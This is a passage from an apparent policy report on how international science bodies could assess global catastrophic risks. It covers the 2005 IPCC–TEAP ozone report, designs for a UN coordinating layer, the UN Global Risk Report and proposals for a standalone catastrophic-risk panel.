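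Informal contact between the IPCC and IPBES is stronger. Jim Skea, who chairs the IPCC, told the February session that the two bodies already share a community of scientists who work on both subjects, and he has observer status on IPBES's expert panel. Earth Negotiations Bulletin also notes that delegates discussed how much impact a product can have without government approval. They did not settle this question, which applies directly to workshops.

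### The 2005 report on ozone and climate

The earlier joint report dealt with a conflict between the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, and the climate treaty. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators, destroy ozone and also warm the climate. Under the protocol, manufacturers replaced many of them with hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do less of both, and with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't destroy ozone but still trap heat. A company that followed the protocol could therefore switch to a gas that the climate treaty was meant to limit. Developing countries feared that they would have to replace their equipment twice.

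In October 2002 the parties to the climate convention invited the IPCC and the Montreal Protocol's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) to write a single report by early 2005, and the parties to the Montreal Protocol repeated the invitation a month later. The IPCC's *Proposals for Special Reports, Methodology Reports and Technical Papers* (2003) explains that the planners wanted one report because two would duplicate work and be less complete. It adds that developing countries could not wait for the IPCC's next main assessment in 2007 because they were already choosing replacements for CFCs.

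Three co-chairs from the IPCC and three from the technology panel formed the steering committee. They divided the report into three parts and gave each to the groups that knew the most about it:

1. The IPCC's physical scientists covered the chemistry of the atmosphere and the links between ozone and climate.
2. Its specialists on cutting emissions worked with the technology panel on alternatives for each use, such as refrigeration, insulating foam and fire protection.
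3. The technology panel estimated future supply and demand.

The plan set aside about 1.5 million Swiss francs, more than half of it for an approval session that was also meant to cover another report. Governments first sent written comments, which the IPCC compiled in its *Collated Comments from Governments and Organizations on the Draft Summary for Policymakers* (2005). Delegates then met in Addis Ababa from 6 to 8 April 2005 to approve the summary. IPCC (2005) records that the full plenary accepted the outcome without comment on the last evening. Only one plenary had to approve the text, because the technology panel's reports do not need government approval.

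The IPCC's *Safeguarding the Ozone Layer and the Global Climate System* (2005) reported in its summary that the combined warming effect of annual emissions of CFCs, HCFCs and HFCs fell by about two thirds during the 1990s. It also identified a gap between the treaties. Old refrigerators, foams and stockpiles still held "banks" of these gases equivalent to about 21 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, and neither treaty required anyone to stop the CFCs and HCFCs in them from leaking. The original plan did not call for an assessment of these banks, but the authors realised early on that the report would make little sense without one.

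### What the 2005 report changed

TEAP's *Report of the Task Force on HCFC Issues* (2007) describes what the parties to the Montreal Protocol did next. They first asked for a supplement on what the findings meant for the ozone layer, and received it before the end of 2005. They then invited governments to suggest practical measures. A one-day workshop in July 2006 compiled these into a list but did not rank them. The list did not account for timing, so some benefits could have been counted twice. That autumn the parties commissioned a closer study of the measures, focusing on HCFCs. UNFCCC's *Information on consideration by the Meeting of the Parties* shows that the climate convention's scientific committee also wanted to know how the ozone parties were dealing with the report.

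Some governments had wanted a separate study of the Clean Development Mechanism, through which rich countries paid for emission cuts in developing ones under the Kyoto Protocol. The parties combined the two studies because the subjects were closely connected. Factories that make HCFC-22 also produce HFC-23, a very powerful greenhouse gas, and some could sell credits for destroying it. TEAP found that the credits could bring in up to ten times the cost of destroying the gas, and at expected carbon prices would be worth more than the HCFC-22 itself. In effect, a climate scheme was subsidising a chemical that the ozone treaty was trying to phase out. Specialists who looked at only one of the treaties could easily have missed this.

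In September 2007 all 191 parties agreed to phase out HCFCs faster. Developing countries would freeze their use in 2013 instead of 2016 and cut it by 97.5% by 2030, whereas the old rules had let them continue until 2040. *Landmark Agreement to Strengthen Montreal Protocol Provides Powerful Climate Mitigation* (Kaniaru, Shende and Zaelke, 2008) estimates that the faster phase-out would avoid emissions of 16 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent or more by 2040, depending on what replaced the HCFCs.

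The 2005 report deserves only part of the credit. Kaniaru and colleagues put more weight on a 2007 paper by Guus Velders and others, which calculated how much the Montreal Protocol had already done for the climate. Nine countries had proposed a faster phase-out that March, and several of them cited the paper, according to slides from NOAA, the US ocean and atmosphere agency. NOAA scientists helped write the paper, so the agency is not a neutral source. The paper and the report weren't independent influences, because Velders had been a lead author of the report and Stephen Andersen, who co-wrote the paper, had sat on the report's steering committee.

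A faster phase-out was not clearly among the report's own proposals. TEAP notes that the report and its supplement did not always address the idea explicitly, and that governments added it to the list of measures later. The report did emphasise the banks, but stronger incentives to recover and destroy the gases in them were still lacking when Kaniaru and his co-authors wrote in 2008. The report seems to have helped mainly by giving both groups of governments the same figures and starting a series of further studies. It was much less successful at getting governments to adopt its advice.

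### Why the 2005 report had more effect

Both projects drew on scientists who already knew each other's fields. This probably made the work faster, but it can't explain why one project led to new rules and the other mostly to more meetings.

A better explanation is that the 2005 report was written for bodies that wanted it and could act on it. The parties to the Montreal Protocol could speed up the phase-out of a chemical they already controlled without asking national parliaments to ratify a new agreement. They met every year and could send the technology panel a new question each time. The workshop, by contrast, began as one plenary's request, which the other never formally answered, and no treaty body had promised to consider the result. An earlier IPCC special report, *Aviation and the Global Atmosphere*, was also a response to two bodies, the UN's aviation agency and the parties to the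 Montreal Protocol.

The 2005 report also addressed a narrow question. It covered a few families of chemicals in known uses, left out HFCs and related gases from sources such as aluminium production, and mostly considered options for cutting emissions only up to 2015. The workshop covered farming, forests, oceans, energy, conservation and government policy, so its conclusions were more general and no single negotiation could take them up.

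Timing also helped the 2002 invitation, which came soon after the IPCC had finished a main assessment. The 2019 request arrived when IPCC authors were busy with another. A joint project has to fit both bodies' schedules, which will often differ when assessment cycles last several years.

The need for two approvals may be the largest obstacle, but few other pairs of bodies would face it in the same form. The ozone panels and the One Health panel don't use line-by-line approval, so if either the IPCC or IPBES worked with one of them, a single round would be enough. The 2005 report took two and a half years from invitation to approval, half the minimum that IPBES estimated for a joint assessment with the IPCC. These lessons come from only two cases, and the IPCC took part in both.

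### Would this work for UNSCEAR and a pandemic monitor?

The success of joint work seems to depend less on how similar the disciplines are than on whether somebody needs the answer. The IPCC and IPBES are very similar bodies, but they managed only a workshop together. The 2005 report brought atmospheric scientists together with specialists in refrigerators and foam, and it had more effect than the workshop.

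Suppose governments wanted to know what would happen if a serious reactor accident struck a country during a pandemic. UNSCEAR could estimate how many people would fall ill at given doses of radiation. A successor to the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board could estimate how many hospital beds and nurses would be available. WHO, which already has ties to both bodies, would be an obvious user of these estimates.

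The two bodies would still find it hard to write a text together. UNSCEAR avoids totals that it considers too uncertain, while the Board is used to giving blunt verdicts, and few experts are likely to have worked for both. Using the three-part structure of the 2005 report could avoid some of these problems. UNSCEAR could write about illness and the Board about hospitals, each under its own rules, and a small joint group could write a third part connecting the two. That group would need people who understand both subjects, and unlike the organisers of the 2020 workshop, it could not expect to find dozens of them on an existing list.

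Staff and money would be a more immediate problem. UNSCEAR is short of both, and the Board is about to close without an agreed successor. Even a workshop usually needs a government's support, as the two on biodiversity and climate did. No country has yet volunteered to bring radiation and pandemic specialists together.

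## How would a coordinating layer over existing bodies work?

The organisers of the 2005 report and the 2020 workshop found the experts, matched the timetables and decided who would write what, but each arrangement ended when the work was finished. A coordinating layer would give that job to permanent staff. The UN has no such layer for catastrophic risks, but the records of its many coordination bodies on other subjects give a fair idea of what one could achieve.

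### The parts of the design

The coordinating layer could sensibly start with eight members: UNSCEAR, the ozone panels, the IPCC, IPBES, the One Health panel, the asteroid warning network, the food security committee's expert panel and the UN's new scientific panel on AI. The panel on the effects of nuclear war would be a ninth until it reports in 2027, and a pandemic monitor could join if governments agree to create one.

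If each of the eight bodies kept in touch with every other, they would have 8 × 7 ÷ 2 = 28 links to maintain, compared with eight if they all went through a hub. A ninth member would add eight links without a hub but only one with it. This comparison slightly overstates the hub's advantage, because some pairs, such as the asteroid network and the One Health panel, have almost nothing to discuss. A hub can also become a bottleneck. Continuity is a better argument for a hub, since informal contacts tend to lapse when people change jobs. Rhodes and Kemp note that the same concern led the space agencies' asteroid planning group to make the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs its permanent secretariat.

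One workable version of the layer would have five parts:

1. A secretariat of six to eight people, who track what each body is working on and when its next chance to take on a question will come.
2. A committee of the bodies' chairs, which meets twice a year and decides what the secretariat should pursue.
3. Common definitions, along with the minimum standards for reporting probabilities, deaths and shared pathways.
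4. A right to request work. The committee would send a body a written question, and the body would have six months to accept it, decline it or offer something smaller. The secretariat would publish the reply.
5. A synthesis report every four years, based on findings that the members have already published, with a list of the questions that nobody could answer.

UNSCEAR's secretariat has eight posts and a regular budget of about $1.2 million a year, so the layer might cost $1 million to $2 million, plus travel. Because it would produce a synthesis report, the layer would resemble a synthesis panel, but it would use a temporary writing team for each report instead of a standing group of experts.

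Much of this could begin without a vote in the General Assembly:

| Part | What the bodies could do by agreement | What would need a General Assembly resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions and standards | Adopt them in an annex to their own reports | Nothing |
| Committee of chairs | Meet informally; a formal role for the IPCC and IPBES would probably need their plenaries' consent | Making the committee an official UN body |
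| Secretariat | Find a host and voluntary donors | Posts paid from the UN's regular budget |
| Requests for work | Ask, and promise each other an answer | A duty to reply, for bodies that the Assembly created |
| Synthesis report | Publish it under the committee's name | A regular place on the Assembly's agenda |

Agencies have written joint reports informally before. The UN Environment Management Group's *Summary of Action Points* (2024) records that UN organisations agreed to form a task team and write a system-wide report for Stockholm+50, a 2022 environment meeting.

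A General Assembly resolution would give the coordinating layer more authority, but it wouldn't bind every member body. The Assembly can instruct UNSCEAR, which it created, but it can only invite cooperation from the IPCC and IPBES, which answer to their own plenaries, and from the ozone panels, which answer to the parties to a treaty. Funding is harder to get than a mandate, because the UN Charter requires a two-thirds majority for budget decisions and the Assembly's budget committee usually tries to reach them by consensus.

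Under this design, the General Assembly would commission a report on the sudden loss of sunlight, perhaps at the suggestion of the Committee on World Food Security, which would have the most use for it. The secretariat would divide the subject into questions for the members. Figures for soot would come from the nuclear war panel's 2027 report, figures for ultraviolet light from the ozone panels, and figures for harvests and famine from the food committee's experts. The World Meteorological Organization could probably assemble climate modellers to work on the cooling faster than the IPCC could. The layer would have to pay outside volcanologists and asteroid scientists for figures on sulphate and dust, because no member covers those subjects. A writing team of about a dozen people, nominated by the members, would combine the parts. Each body would check the passages based on its own work, and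 the committee of chairs would approve the whole report. Governments would comment on a draft but would not edit the final text.

### What can UN coordination bodies compel?

None of the UN's coordination bodies can order a member to do anything. The most senior is the Chief Executives Board, where the Secretary-General meets the heads of about 30 UN organisations twice a year. Each head answers to a governing body of member states, which sets the organisation's programme and need not follow what the Board agrees. The UN Committee for Programme and Coordination's *Draft report* (2025) describes a May 2025 discussion of the Board's work in which one delegation objected to imposing system-wide approaches without the governing bodies' consent.

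The UN System Chief Executives Board for Coordination does most of its policy work through its High-level Committee on Programmes. Its *Annual overview report of the United Nations System Chief Executives Board* (2026) describes how the committee dealt with demographic change. Members first discussed the subject in April 2025 and set up a task team of 18 organisations in July. The team mapped existing policies and coordination mechanisms, then drafted common messages so that UN organisations would "speak with one voice". The committee approved the messages at its next regular session, and the Board endorsed them. After a Board discussion in 2024, a team of 23 carried out a similar exercise on organised crime and produced a list of recommendations and joint actions.

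The committee also ran a working group on AI from 2020 to 2025. The group wrote principles for the UN's own use of AI and a white paper on governance, and built a searchable directory of more than 700 AI projects across the UN. In 2019 Rhodes and Kemp thought it unclear whether the Board's coordination on AI would succeed. That coordination has helped UN organisations learn what the others are doing, but none of the group's products estimates how dangerous AI could become. The committee closed the group in 2025 because its subsidiary groups are meant to be temporary, and supported turning the group into an independent mechanism.

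The overview is the Board's account of itself, and other UN reviewers have been more critical. *UN80 Initiative Launches Report Reviewing Implementation of Mandates*, from IISD, a think tank that follows UN negotiations, describes a review of how the UN carries out the tasks governments give it. The reviewers found gaps in accountability for results across the system and recommended making better use of system-wide coordination platforms.

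In 2012 the Joint Inspection Unit, the UN system's independent evaluator, examined UN-Oceans, which links the UN organisations that work on the sea. The inspectors found that its members mainly exchanged information and that it had no secretariat or budget of its own, and they recommended a small dedicated secretariat. A committee of chairs with no staff of its own would probably also end up mainly exchanging information, because each chair already has a full-time job elsewhere.

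UN-Water, which coordinates more than 30 UN organisations, has a secretariat and has combined its members' data in synthesis reports on the UN's goal for water and sanitation. But it can't tell a member what to study. In 2023, twenty years after UN-Water began, the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General for a single UN strategy on water and sanitation. Governments evidently thought the work was still too fragmented.

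The Quadripartite, the four agencies behind the One Health panel, rests on a memorandum of understanding, so it depends on each agency's continued consent. They have agreed a joint plan for 2022 to 2026, which is more than most coordination bodies manage. In 2024 governments at the General Assembly invited them to consult all member states on the design of an independent panel on antimicrobial resistance and then establish it. The invitation suggests that governments will trust a group of agencies with a substantial task, although they wanted a say in how the agencies did it.

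The Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board is the closest in form to a committee of chairs. António Guterres created the present version in 2023 with seven outside scientists, the chief scientists of several UN organisations and the rector of the United Nations University. It advises him and can publish short briefs quickly, and has published one on verifying claims about advanced AI. Guterres created the board without a General Assembly resolution, so his successor can end it without one. Ban Ki-moon's earlier board ended in 2016, his last year in office, and Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026. A coordinating layer that started informally would be just as easy to end, which is a good reason to seek a resolution once it has produced results.

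### The ocean precedent

The closest precedent for a synthesis across existing reports is the "Assessment of Assessments", a review of what was known about the state of the ocean. Governments agreed at the 2002 Johannesburg summit on sustainable development to report regularly on the marine environment worldwide. Many regional bodies, fishery organisations and scientific groups already published their own assessments, so in 2005 the UN General Assembly decided to review those first. UNEP and UNESCO's ocean commission led the work, and a group of experts reported the results in 2009.

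The experts reviewed several hundred assessments region by region and judged how influential and reliable they were, using much the same tests of credibility, relevance and legitimacy that Cash and colleagues had proposed. They found that coverage was uneven, methods and baselines differed, and few assessments combined the condition of the sea with its social and economic importance. They could therefore tell governments a lot about the quality of ocean assessment, but couldn't determine from those reports whether the ocean as a whole was getting better or worse.

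Governments then commissioned a full World Ocean Assessment, which experts finished in 2015. They relied on existing research but organised the work around a single outline and wrote new chapters where earlier assessments had left gaps. They also considered the environment, the economy and society together.

The Assessment of Assessments was still useful as the first phase of the regular process governments had wanted since 2002, because it gave the later authors a framework and a list of gaps. But the precedent suggests that reports written to different standards can't be combined into one picture afterwards, however skilled the people who try. A cross-hazard report would be harder still, since it would have to cover asteroids and viruses, while the ocean experts had a single physical system to describe. The layer's first synthesis report should therefore probably resemble the 2009 review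 and leave comparisons of risk to a second report, after the members have applied common standards for a full cycle.

A coordinating layer could also be slow. The first World Ocean Assessment came ten years after the decision to review existing assessments. On that schedule, much of what a first report found about AI or synthetic biology would be obsolete long before it was published.

### The UN's own cross-hazard exercise

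The UN already publishes a report that covers many hazards together. Guterres proposed a Global Risk Report in 2021, and his office released the first in July 2025. It is titled *United Nations Global Risk Report 2024* because the survey behind it was done in 2024.

The United Nations identified over 100 risks from more than 40 existing risk reports. Researchers at the University of Denver reviewed the literature on each risk, estimated how likely it was to occur by 2050 and considered its possible impact. After consultations with UN organisations, senior officials approved a list of 28 risks. This part of the work was fairly close to a scientific assessment, but its purpose was to choose the survey questions.

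Respondents then rated how likely and how severe each risk was on scales of 1 to 7. The UN received 1,786 responses and kept 1,111 after removing those that were mostly incomplete, lacked consent, were extra responses from the same member state or could not be classified. Representatives of 83 member states took part. Of all respondents, 46.3% came from Europe and Northern America, compared with 19.7% from sub-Saharan Africa and 10% from Latin America and the Caribbean.

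Inaction on climate change ranked first for importance, a combination of likelihood and severity. Large-scale pollution ranked second, weapons of mass destruction 16th, and "space-based events" last.

These rankings are of little use for comparing catastrophic risks. The survey defined a global risk as something that would have a "significant negative impact" on much of humanity, a far lower threshold than the death of 10% of people. It also combined very different hazards. Asteroid impacts and solar storms were both "space-based events", and a magnitude 7 eruption would have fallen under "natural hazards" together with ordinary floods, so even respondents who knew a great deal about volcanoes could not rate that risk separately.

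The report's map of how risks connect has a similar weakness. Each respondent received five risks at random. For each one, they named another risk that would cause it, one that would worsen it and one that would follow from it. At most about 200 respondents answered about each risk, and many were probably answering outside their own field. They considered geopolitical tension the most connected risk, which is plausible, but their answers can't show how strongly tension raises the chance of war or which precautions would reduce it.

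The second edition, released in September 2026, shows how quickly opinions change. Xinhua reports that biodiversity decline fell 17 places in the ranking by imminence in two years, while a global financial crisis and a supply chain collapse each rose 12. The United Nations found that 36% of respondents expected a large-scale war within a year.

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) is the 21st edition of a similar annual survey and covers the views of more than 1,300 experts. The UN's version adds official responses from governments and a question about how well international institutions are prepared. Respondents to the UN's first edition gave these institutions 4.7 out of 7 for identifying risks and 4.1 for reducing them. They most often chose weak governance or coordination as the barrier to better risk management, with 1,568 mentions, compared with 871 for incorrect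 prioritisation of risks and 823 for inadequate data and information.

Supporters of a coordinating layer can fairly cite those answers, although people who answer a UN survey may be more likely than most to see coordination as the solution. The layer's secretariat could also improve the survey at little cost by splitting the broadest categories and printing the assessment bodies' findings next to the results, so readers could see where public worry and scientific evidence differ. Guterres has not promised a third edition, and the next Secretary-General will decide whether there is one.

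### What became of the emergency platform

In a March 2023 policy brief, UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an Emergency Platform for crises that spread across several sectors and countries. It would be "a set of protocols" rather than a permanent body. Governments would give the Secretary-General standing authority to activate it in a sufficiently severe global shock. It would then bring together governments, UN agencies, development banks, companies and others.

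Governments did not grant that authority. In the Pact for the Future, adopted in September 2024, they asked the Secretary-General only to "consider approaches" to strengthen the UN's response. The text, reproduced in the United Nations' *Action 54(a)*, requires him to work within existing authorities, consult member states, and avoid duplicating the work of bodies that already handle emergencies. The Stimson Center's *Complex Global Shocks, Emergency Platforms, and United Nations Reform* (2024) had identified three questions that an agreement would leave open: who could activate a platform, who would pay for it, and whether countries were on good enough terms to use it.

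UN officials formed an internal task team by April 2025 and completed a short paper, with a map of existing mechanisms, by June. They planned to consult governments in the last quarter of the year. According to IISD, Guterres promised in the first Global Risk Report to finish standard procedures for such shocks by December 2025. Governments reviewed progress on the Pact in July 2026. IISD's account (2026) of the review covers development finance, AI and future generations but doesn't mention the procedures or a platform.

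The idea still has supporters. In *UN Global Risk Report Highlights Pandemic and Biorisk Vulnerabilities* (2025), the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the COVID-19 response, repeated its call for a threats council or an emergency platform that could mobilise quickly in a crisis.

A platform for responding to emergencies would do a different job from a layer that coordinates assessments, so what happened to the platform is only a rough guide to how governments would receive the layer. Governments objected to giving the Secretary-General a power he could use without asking them first. The layer would require much less of them, because a request for a study commits nobody to act on the study. But they would probably object in the same way to a proposal that described the layer as an authority over existing bodies.

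### The case for a layer

The most obvious advantage of a coordinating layer is its lower cost. A standalone panel would have to recruit experts on every hazard, including many who already serve elsewhere, while the layer would need only a few coordinators and a temporary writing team.

The layer could also rely on its members' credibility, which a new panel would need years to earn. But an IPCC figure is an IPCC finding only in its original context. Once a writing team combines it with estimates of soot and crop losses, the result is the team's own finding. The disclaimer on the IPCC–IPBES workshop report shows that parent bodies may not stand behind joint work. The layer would therefore need each member to confirm in writing that the synthesis report uses its findings correctly.

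Finally, the layer would leave existing mandates unchanged. Governments care about this, as the language on duplication in the Pact for the Future shows, and so do the existing bodies, which would have little reason to help a rival. This approach would also suit the UN80 Initiative, Guterres's current reform programme, which aims to make the UN smaller and more coherent.

### The case against, and some replies

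Critics can point out that the layer would have no authority. A body busy with its own work could decline every request, and the record of UN coordination suggests that many would.

Publishing the replies would help a little, because a body that declined to study a worldwide harvest failure would have to give its reasons. A request from someone the body already serves would help more. The IPCC and the ozone technology panel wrote their 2005 report because the parties to two treaties had asked for it. The secretariat's most useful skill might therefore be persuading a treaty's parties or a plenary to send the question themselves. Persuading them is slow and may fail, but it requires no new power over the assessment bodies.

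A second worry is that a committee of chairs would agree only on points that none of them objected to. Each chair has governments or agencies to satisfy and an interest in keeping their own hazard prominent. The likely result is a text like the Chief Executives Board's common messages, which every organisation can repeat because they rank nobody's subject below anyone else's. The committee could guard against this by accepting reports by a two-thirds vote and printing any dissent, with the writing team responsible for the conclusions. A body that keeps losing votes could stop supplying information, but on balance this seems a smaller danger than a report with no substance. The committee would have to adopt the voting rule before the first disagreement.

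The objection about gaps is harder to answer, because a layer over existing bodies would have no member to ask about very large eruptions, severe space weather or engineered pathogens. The secretariat could list the gaps in public and pay for a short outside review of eruptions, as in the sunlight report. A short review would not be enough for engineered pathogens, because it would need regular updates and, ideally, access to experts with security clearance. A staff of eight could not manage that, and it would be better to admit this from the start than to let governments think the subject was covered.

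### Dependence on weakened members

The layer would be cheap partly because its members would do most of the work, but several of them are short of money. UN News (2025) reports an estimate that the resources of the whole UN system would fall by a quarter between 2024 and 2026, from $66 billion to $50 billion. The UN System Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *HLCP 49th Session Final Report* (2025) records that many UN organisations had to act abruptly after the recent cuts. An organisation facing such cuts will put its own core programme ahead of a committee's questions.

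The United States has also withdrawn from part of the system. On 7 January 2026 President Donald Trump ordered his government to leave 66 organisations, including 31 UN entities. *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), published in the Federal Register, lists them all. For UN entities, the memorandum defines withdrawal as ending participation or funding "to the extent permitted by law".

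| Body | On the January 2026 list? | Likely effect on a coordinating layer |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC and IPBES | Yes | Two central members lose US money and official participation |
| UN climate convention | Yes | A body that can send questions to the IPCC loses a major government |
| Chief Executives Board, UN-Water, UN-Oceans | Yes | Less money and political support for coordination |
| United Nations University | Yes | Its rector sits on the Scientific Advisory Board |
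| WHO | No; the United States left it separately | Affects the One Health panel and work on pandemics |
| UNSCEAR, UNEP, World Meteorological Organization, Food and Agriculture Organization | No | No withdrawal under this order, but UN-wide cuts can still affect them |
| UN Office for Outer Space Affairs | No | US participation in asteroid work can continue |

The effect differs from one body to another. Governments are full members of the IPCC and IPBES, so each of those bodies loses a delegation. The Chief Executives Board and UN-Water consist of UN organisations, so they keep all their members and mainly lose funding and cooperation. American scientists can still write for the IPCC if another government or an observer organisation nominates them, but they will find it harder without federal support. In early 2025 the US government had already stopped paying for the staff who supported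 an IPCC working group with an American co-chair.

The United States may withdraw from more organisations. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that the review of other organisations was continuing (quoted in Igini, 2026, *Trump Withdraws US From 66 International Organizations, Including Pivotal Climate Treaties*).

These cuts don't settle the choice between the two designs, because a standalone panel would face the same shortage of money and the same absent government. But they make the layer more fragile than its small budget suggests. If UNSCEAR postpones a session or IPBES delays an assessment, the synthesis report loses a chapter, and the secretariat has no experts of its own to write it. The layer should therefore have a modest fund to pay members for the extra work it requests. Even $2 million a year would roughly double the layer's budget. The money would probably have to come from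 a few interested governments, because it would be hard to get new spending into the UN's regular budget while the organisation is cutting posts.

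## How would a standalone panel with its own experts work?

A standalone panel would choose its own subjects and appoint its own experts, so it could assess hazards that no existing body covers, which a coordinating layer could not do. Governments would have to create the panel, and several of their attempts to found scientific panels have been slow.

### The proposed panel on global catastrophic risks

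In *The International Panel on Global Catastrophic Risks (IPGCR)*, Bressler and Alstott (2023) proposed a body whose only job would be to report on risks of human extinction or of a worldwide collapse of civilisation. Danny Bressler set out a fuller version in 2024, which remains the most detailed plan of its kind. Despite the panel's name, its threshold is closer to the usual definition of an existential risk. The Black Death, which by Bressler's figures killed about 13% of humanity, would not qualify because civilisation did not collapse everywhere.

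The UN General Assembly would establish the panel by resolution. Each participating country would send one delegate to an assembly, which would elect a chair and three vice-chairs and vote on the panel's reports. Work would run in five-year cycles and in two groups:

- One group would report on particular hazards. Bressler's examples are nuclear weapons, pandemics, AI, climate change, biodiversity loss, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.
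- The other would report on questions that apply to many hazards, such as how to forecast rare events, how failures spread through complex systems and how to weigh costs against benefits when the possible loss is enormous.

A report would take the following route:

1. The five elected members who run a working group propose a topic, and delegates have a month to vote on it.
2. The same five choose two leaders for the report. For a report on a hazard, one must be a natural scientist or technical expert and the other a social scientist. One must come from a developing economy and one from a developed economy.
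3. The leaders recruit volunteer authors, who spend about a year reviewing published research.
4. Outside experts comment on the draft. A monitor from a separate review team settles disputes between them and the authors, and the panel publishes the comments without names.
5. The authors revise the text and add a summary with policy recommendations. Delegates have two months to comment and say yes or no to each recommendation, so the authors learn how much support it has.
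6. Delegates vote on the final version.

At the end of the cycle, each working group would summarise everything it had published.

The panel's reports would be more useful for comparing risks than those of the existing bodies, for two reasons. Every hazard report would cover the same points, including direct and indirect harm, timing, likelihood and the uncertainty of each estimate. Authors would also describe their disagreements instead of seeking a position they could all accept, and they could include unlikely outcomes that most experts doubt. Describing disagreements matters for a subject like nuclear winter, because an average of the two sides' soot estimates would not match either side's view.

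### What would 90% approval change?

The final text would need approval from 90% of delegates. They would judge the main findings as a whole, the technical summary section by section, and the summary for policymakers line by line.

If all 193 UN member states voted under Bressler's 90% rule, a line would need 174 votes, so twenty governments could block it. Under the IPCC's consensus rule, a single determined government can hold up a line. The nine nuclear-armed states could not block a finding on nuclear winter by themselves under Bressler's rule, but NATO's 32 members could if they voted together.

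The proposal does not say how the panel would count abstentions in the final vote, and much would depend on this. The General Assembly created the panel on the effects of nuclear war by 136 votes to 3, with 29 abstentions. Of the states that voted yes or no, 98% were in favour. If abstentions had counted against approval, support would have been 81%, and the resolution would have failed under a 90% rule.

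Voting has other drawbacks. IPCC delegates can keep rewording a disputed sentence until everyone accepts it, whereas a line that won 85% in a remote vote would be dropped even if a small change could have won it enough support. Topics would also need 90%, so twenty governments could block a report on nuclear weapons before drafting began. The rule prevents one or two governments from obstructing the panel, but a large alliance could still do so, both when topics are chosen and when the text is approved.

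For example, the hazards group's five leading members could propose a report on the sudden loss of sunlight, which 90% of voting delegates would have to approve. The group might then appoint a climate modeller from Germany and a food economist from India to lead the work, and they would recruit fire scientists, volcanologists, asteroid specialists and agronomists into one team. The team could use the nuclear war panel's soot figures without waiting for any other body to accept a request. Delegates would comment on the second draft and vote on the final one. The team would review existing research but do none of its own, so it would still have to report that hardly anyone has studied how crops respond to sudden cooling.

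### Two other proposals

Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff (2019), in *Global Governance and the Emergence of Global Institutions for the 21st Century*, suggest a permanent technical body, at arm's length from governments, to advise the UN's legislative bodies on current and emerging catastrophic risks. It would publish its own reports and possibly have a sub-group for each risk. The body is a small part of a package of reforms and could begin work without the others, which include a world parliamentary assembly with 579 members and, eventually, a General Assembly that could pass binding laws on security and the environment.

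The panel's methods would come partly from the insurance industry. Insurers estimate rare losses by combining the frequency of a hazard with data on exposure and vulnerability. This should work fairly well for eruptions, asteroids and solar storms, but badly for nuclear war and AI, because nobody has a frequency for them. Lopez-Claros and colleagues also call the IPCC an excellent precedent, but governments endorse the IPCC's summaries, which is in tension with the arm's-length principle.

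The other proposal covers only pandemics. *Pathways to an Intergovernmental Panel on Pandemics* (Carlson, Trisos and colleagues, 2025) examines how governments could set up a body that would do for pandemics what the IPCC does for climate change. Existing health panels usually have 10 to 30 members and tend to concentrate on whatever caused the last outbreak. The new panel would draw on a much larger group of scientists and cover a longer span, from the causes of new diseases to recovery from a pandemic.

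They describe three ways to create the panel. A group of governments could found it by agreement, as with IPBES. The UN could create it through its agencies, as with the IPCC, or through a resolution. Governments could also establish it in a treaty, which would set it apart from both the IPCC and IPBES. Bangladesh and a group of African countries proposed this during the negotiations on WHO's Pandemic Agreement, but the proposals disappeared from the drafts after the sixth round of talks. The agreement that countries adopted in May 2025 contains no such panel.

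Carlson and colleagues warn that a pandemic panel that copied the IPCC's procedure might not publish its first report until the late 2030s. They suggest doing quick surveys of the evidence early in the first cycle and having WHO advisory groups keep reviews of urgent questions up to date. A single-hazard panel would find qualified authors more easily than a panel on everything, and health ministries would be obvious users of its work. But it could not tell a finance minister how pandemics compare with other dangers. It also would not necessarily close the gap on engineered pathogens. The paper's list of major open questions does not include them, so governments would have to write them into the mandate.

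### The disaster-risk platform that found no sponsor

Geophysicists proposed something similar to a cross-hazard panel in 2011. The International Union of Geodesy and Geophysics had run a series of workshops on extreme natural hazards, and the workshop partners had called for an intergovernmental body to assess the research. That September, in Rome, the union submitted a resolution to the general assembly of the International Council for Science, a forerunner of the International Science Council. The resolution in effect proposed a platform like the IPCC for disaster risk.

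IRDR's *A proposal from the International Union for Geodesy and Geophysics (IUGG)* (2012) reports that the council ruled the resolution out on procedural grounds. IRDR, or Integrated Research on Disaster Risk, is a research programme that the council co-sponsored. The union reworded the resolution, but a committee rejected it again because the assembly had heard a presentation on disaster risk but had not discussed an assessment, which could be a very substantial commitment. The union said the matter was too urgent to wait for the next assembly. A delegate moved from the floor to accept the resolution and another seconded the motion. After a short discussion, the assembly left the question to its executive board, which asked IRDR for advice in April 2012.

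IRDR had an interest in the outcome because it was already planning its own assessment of disaster research. Its scientific committee met in May 2012 and found the union's proposal very similar. IRDR's study for the board, *Possible development of an Intergovernmental Platform for the Assessment of Disaster Risk*, gives the committee's other reservations. Founding an intergovernmental panel would be long and complicated, and would cost significantly more than IRDR's project. It would also need active support from at least one UN member state, and a UN agency to take it through the political process.

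UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency, liked the idea and sounded out several of its member states. They expressed interest, but by 2013 none had committed. The study still recommended finding a champion for the platform before 2015, when governments were due to replace their main agreement on disaster risk, and suggested that IRDR might be the platform's main actor. The agreement that governments adopted that year, the Sendai Framework, did not create the platform.

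The procedural defeats in Rome probably mattered least, since the board took up the idea within months. The overlap with IRDR's project was a more serious objection, although that project was still looking for money too. Above all, the platform lacked a government willing to spend money and diplomatic effort on it. Advocates of a cross-hazard panel would face the same problem, perhaps in a worse form, because hardly any government has a minister responsible for supervolcanoes, whereas earthquakes and floods kill people every year and have ministries responsible for them.

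### What founding a panel takes

Three later efforts did find sponsors. Their records give some idea of how long it takes to set up a new body and where negotiations stall.

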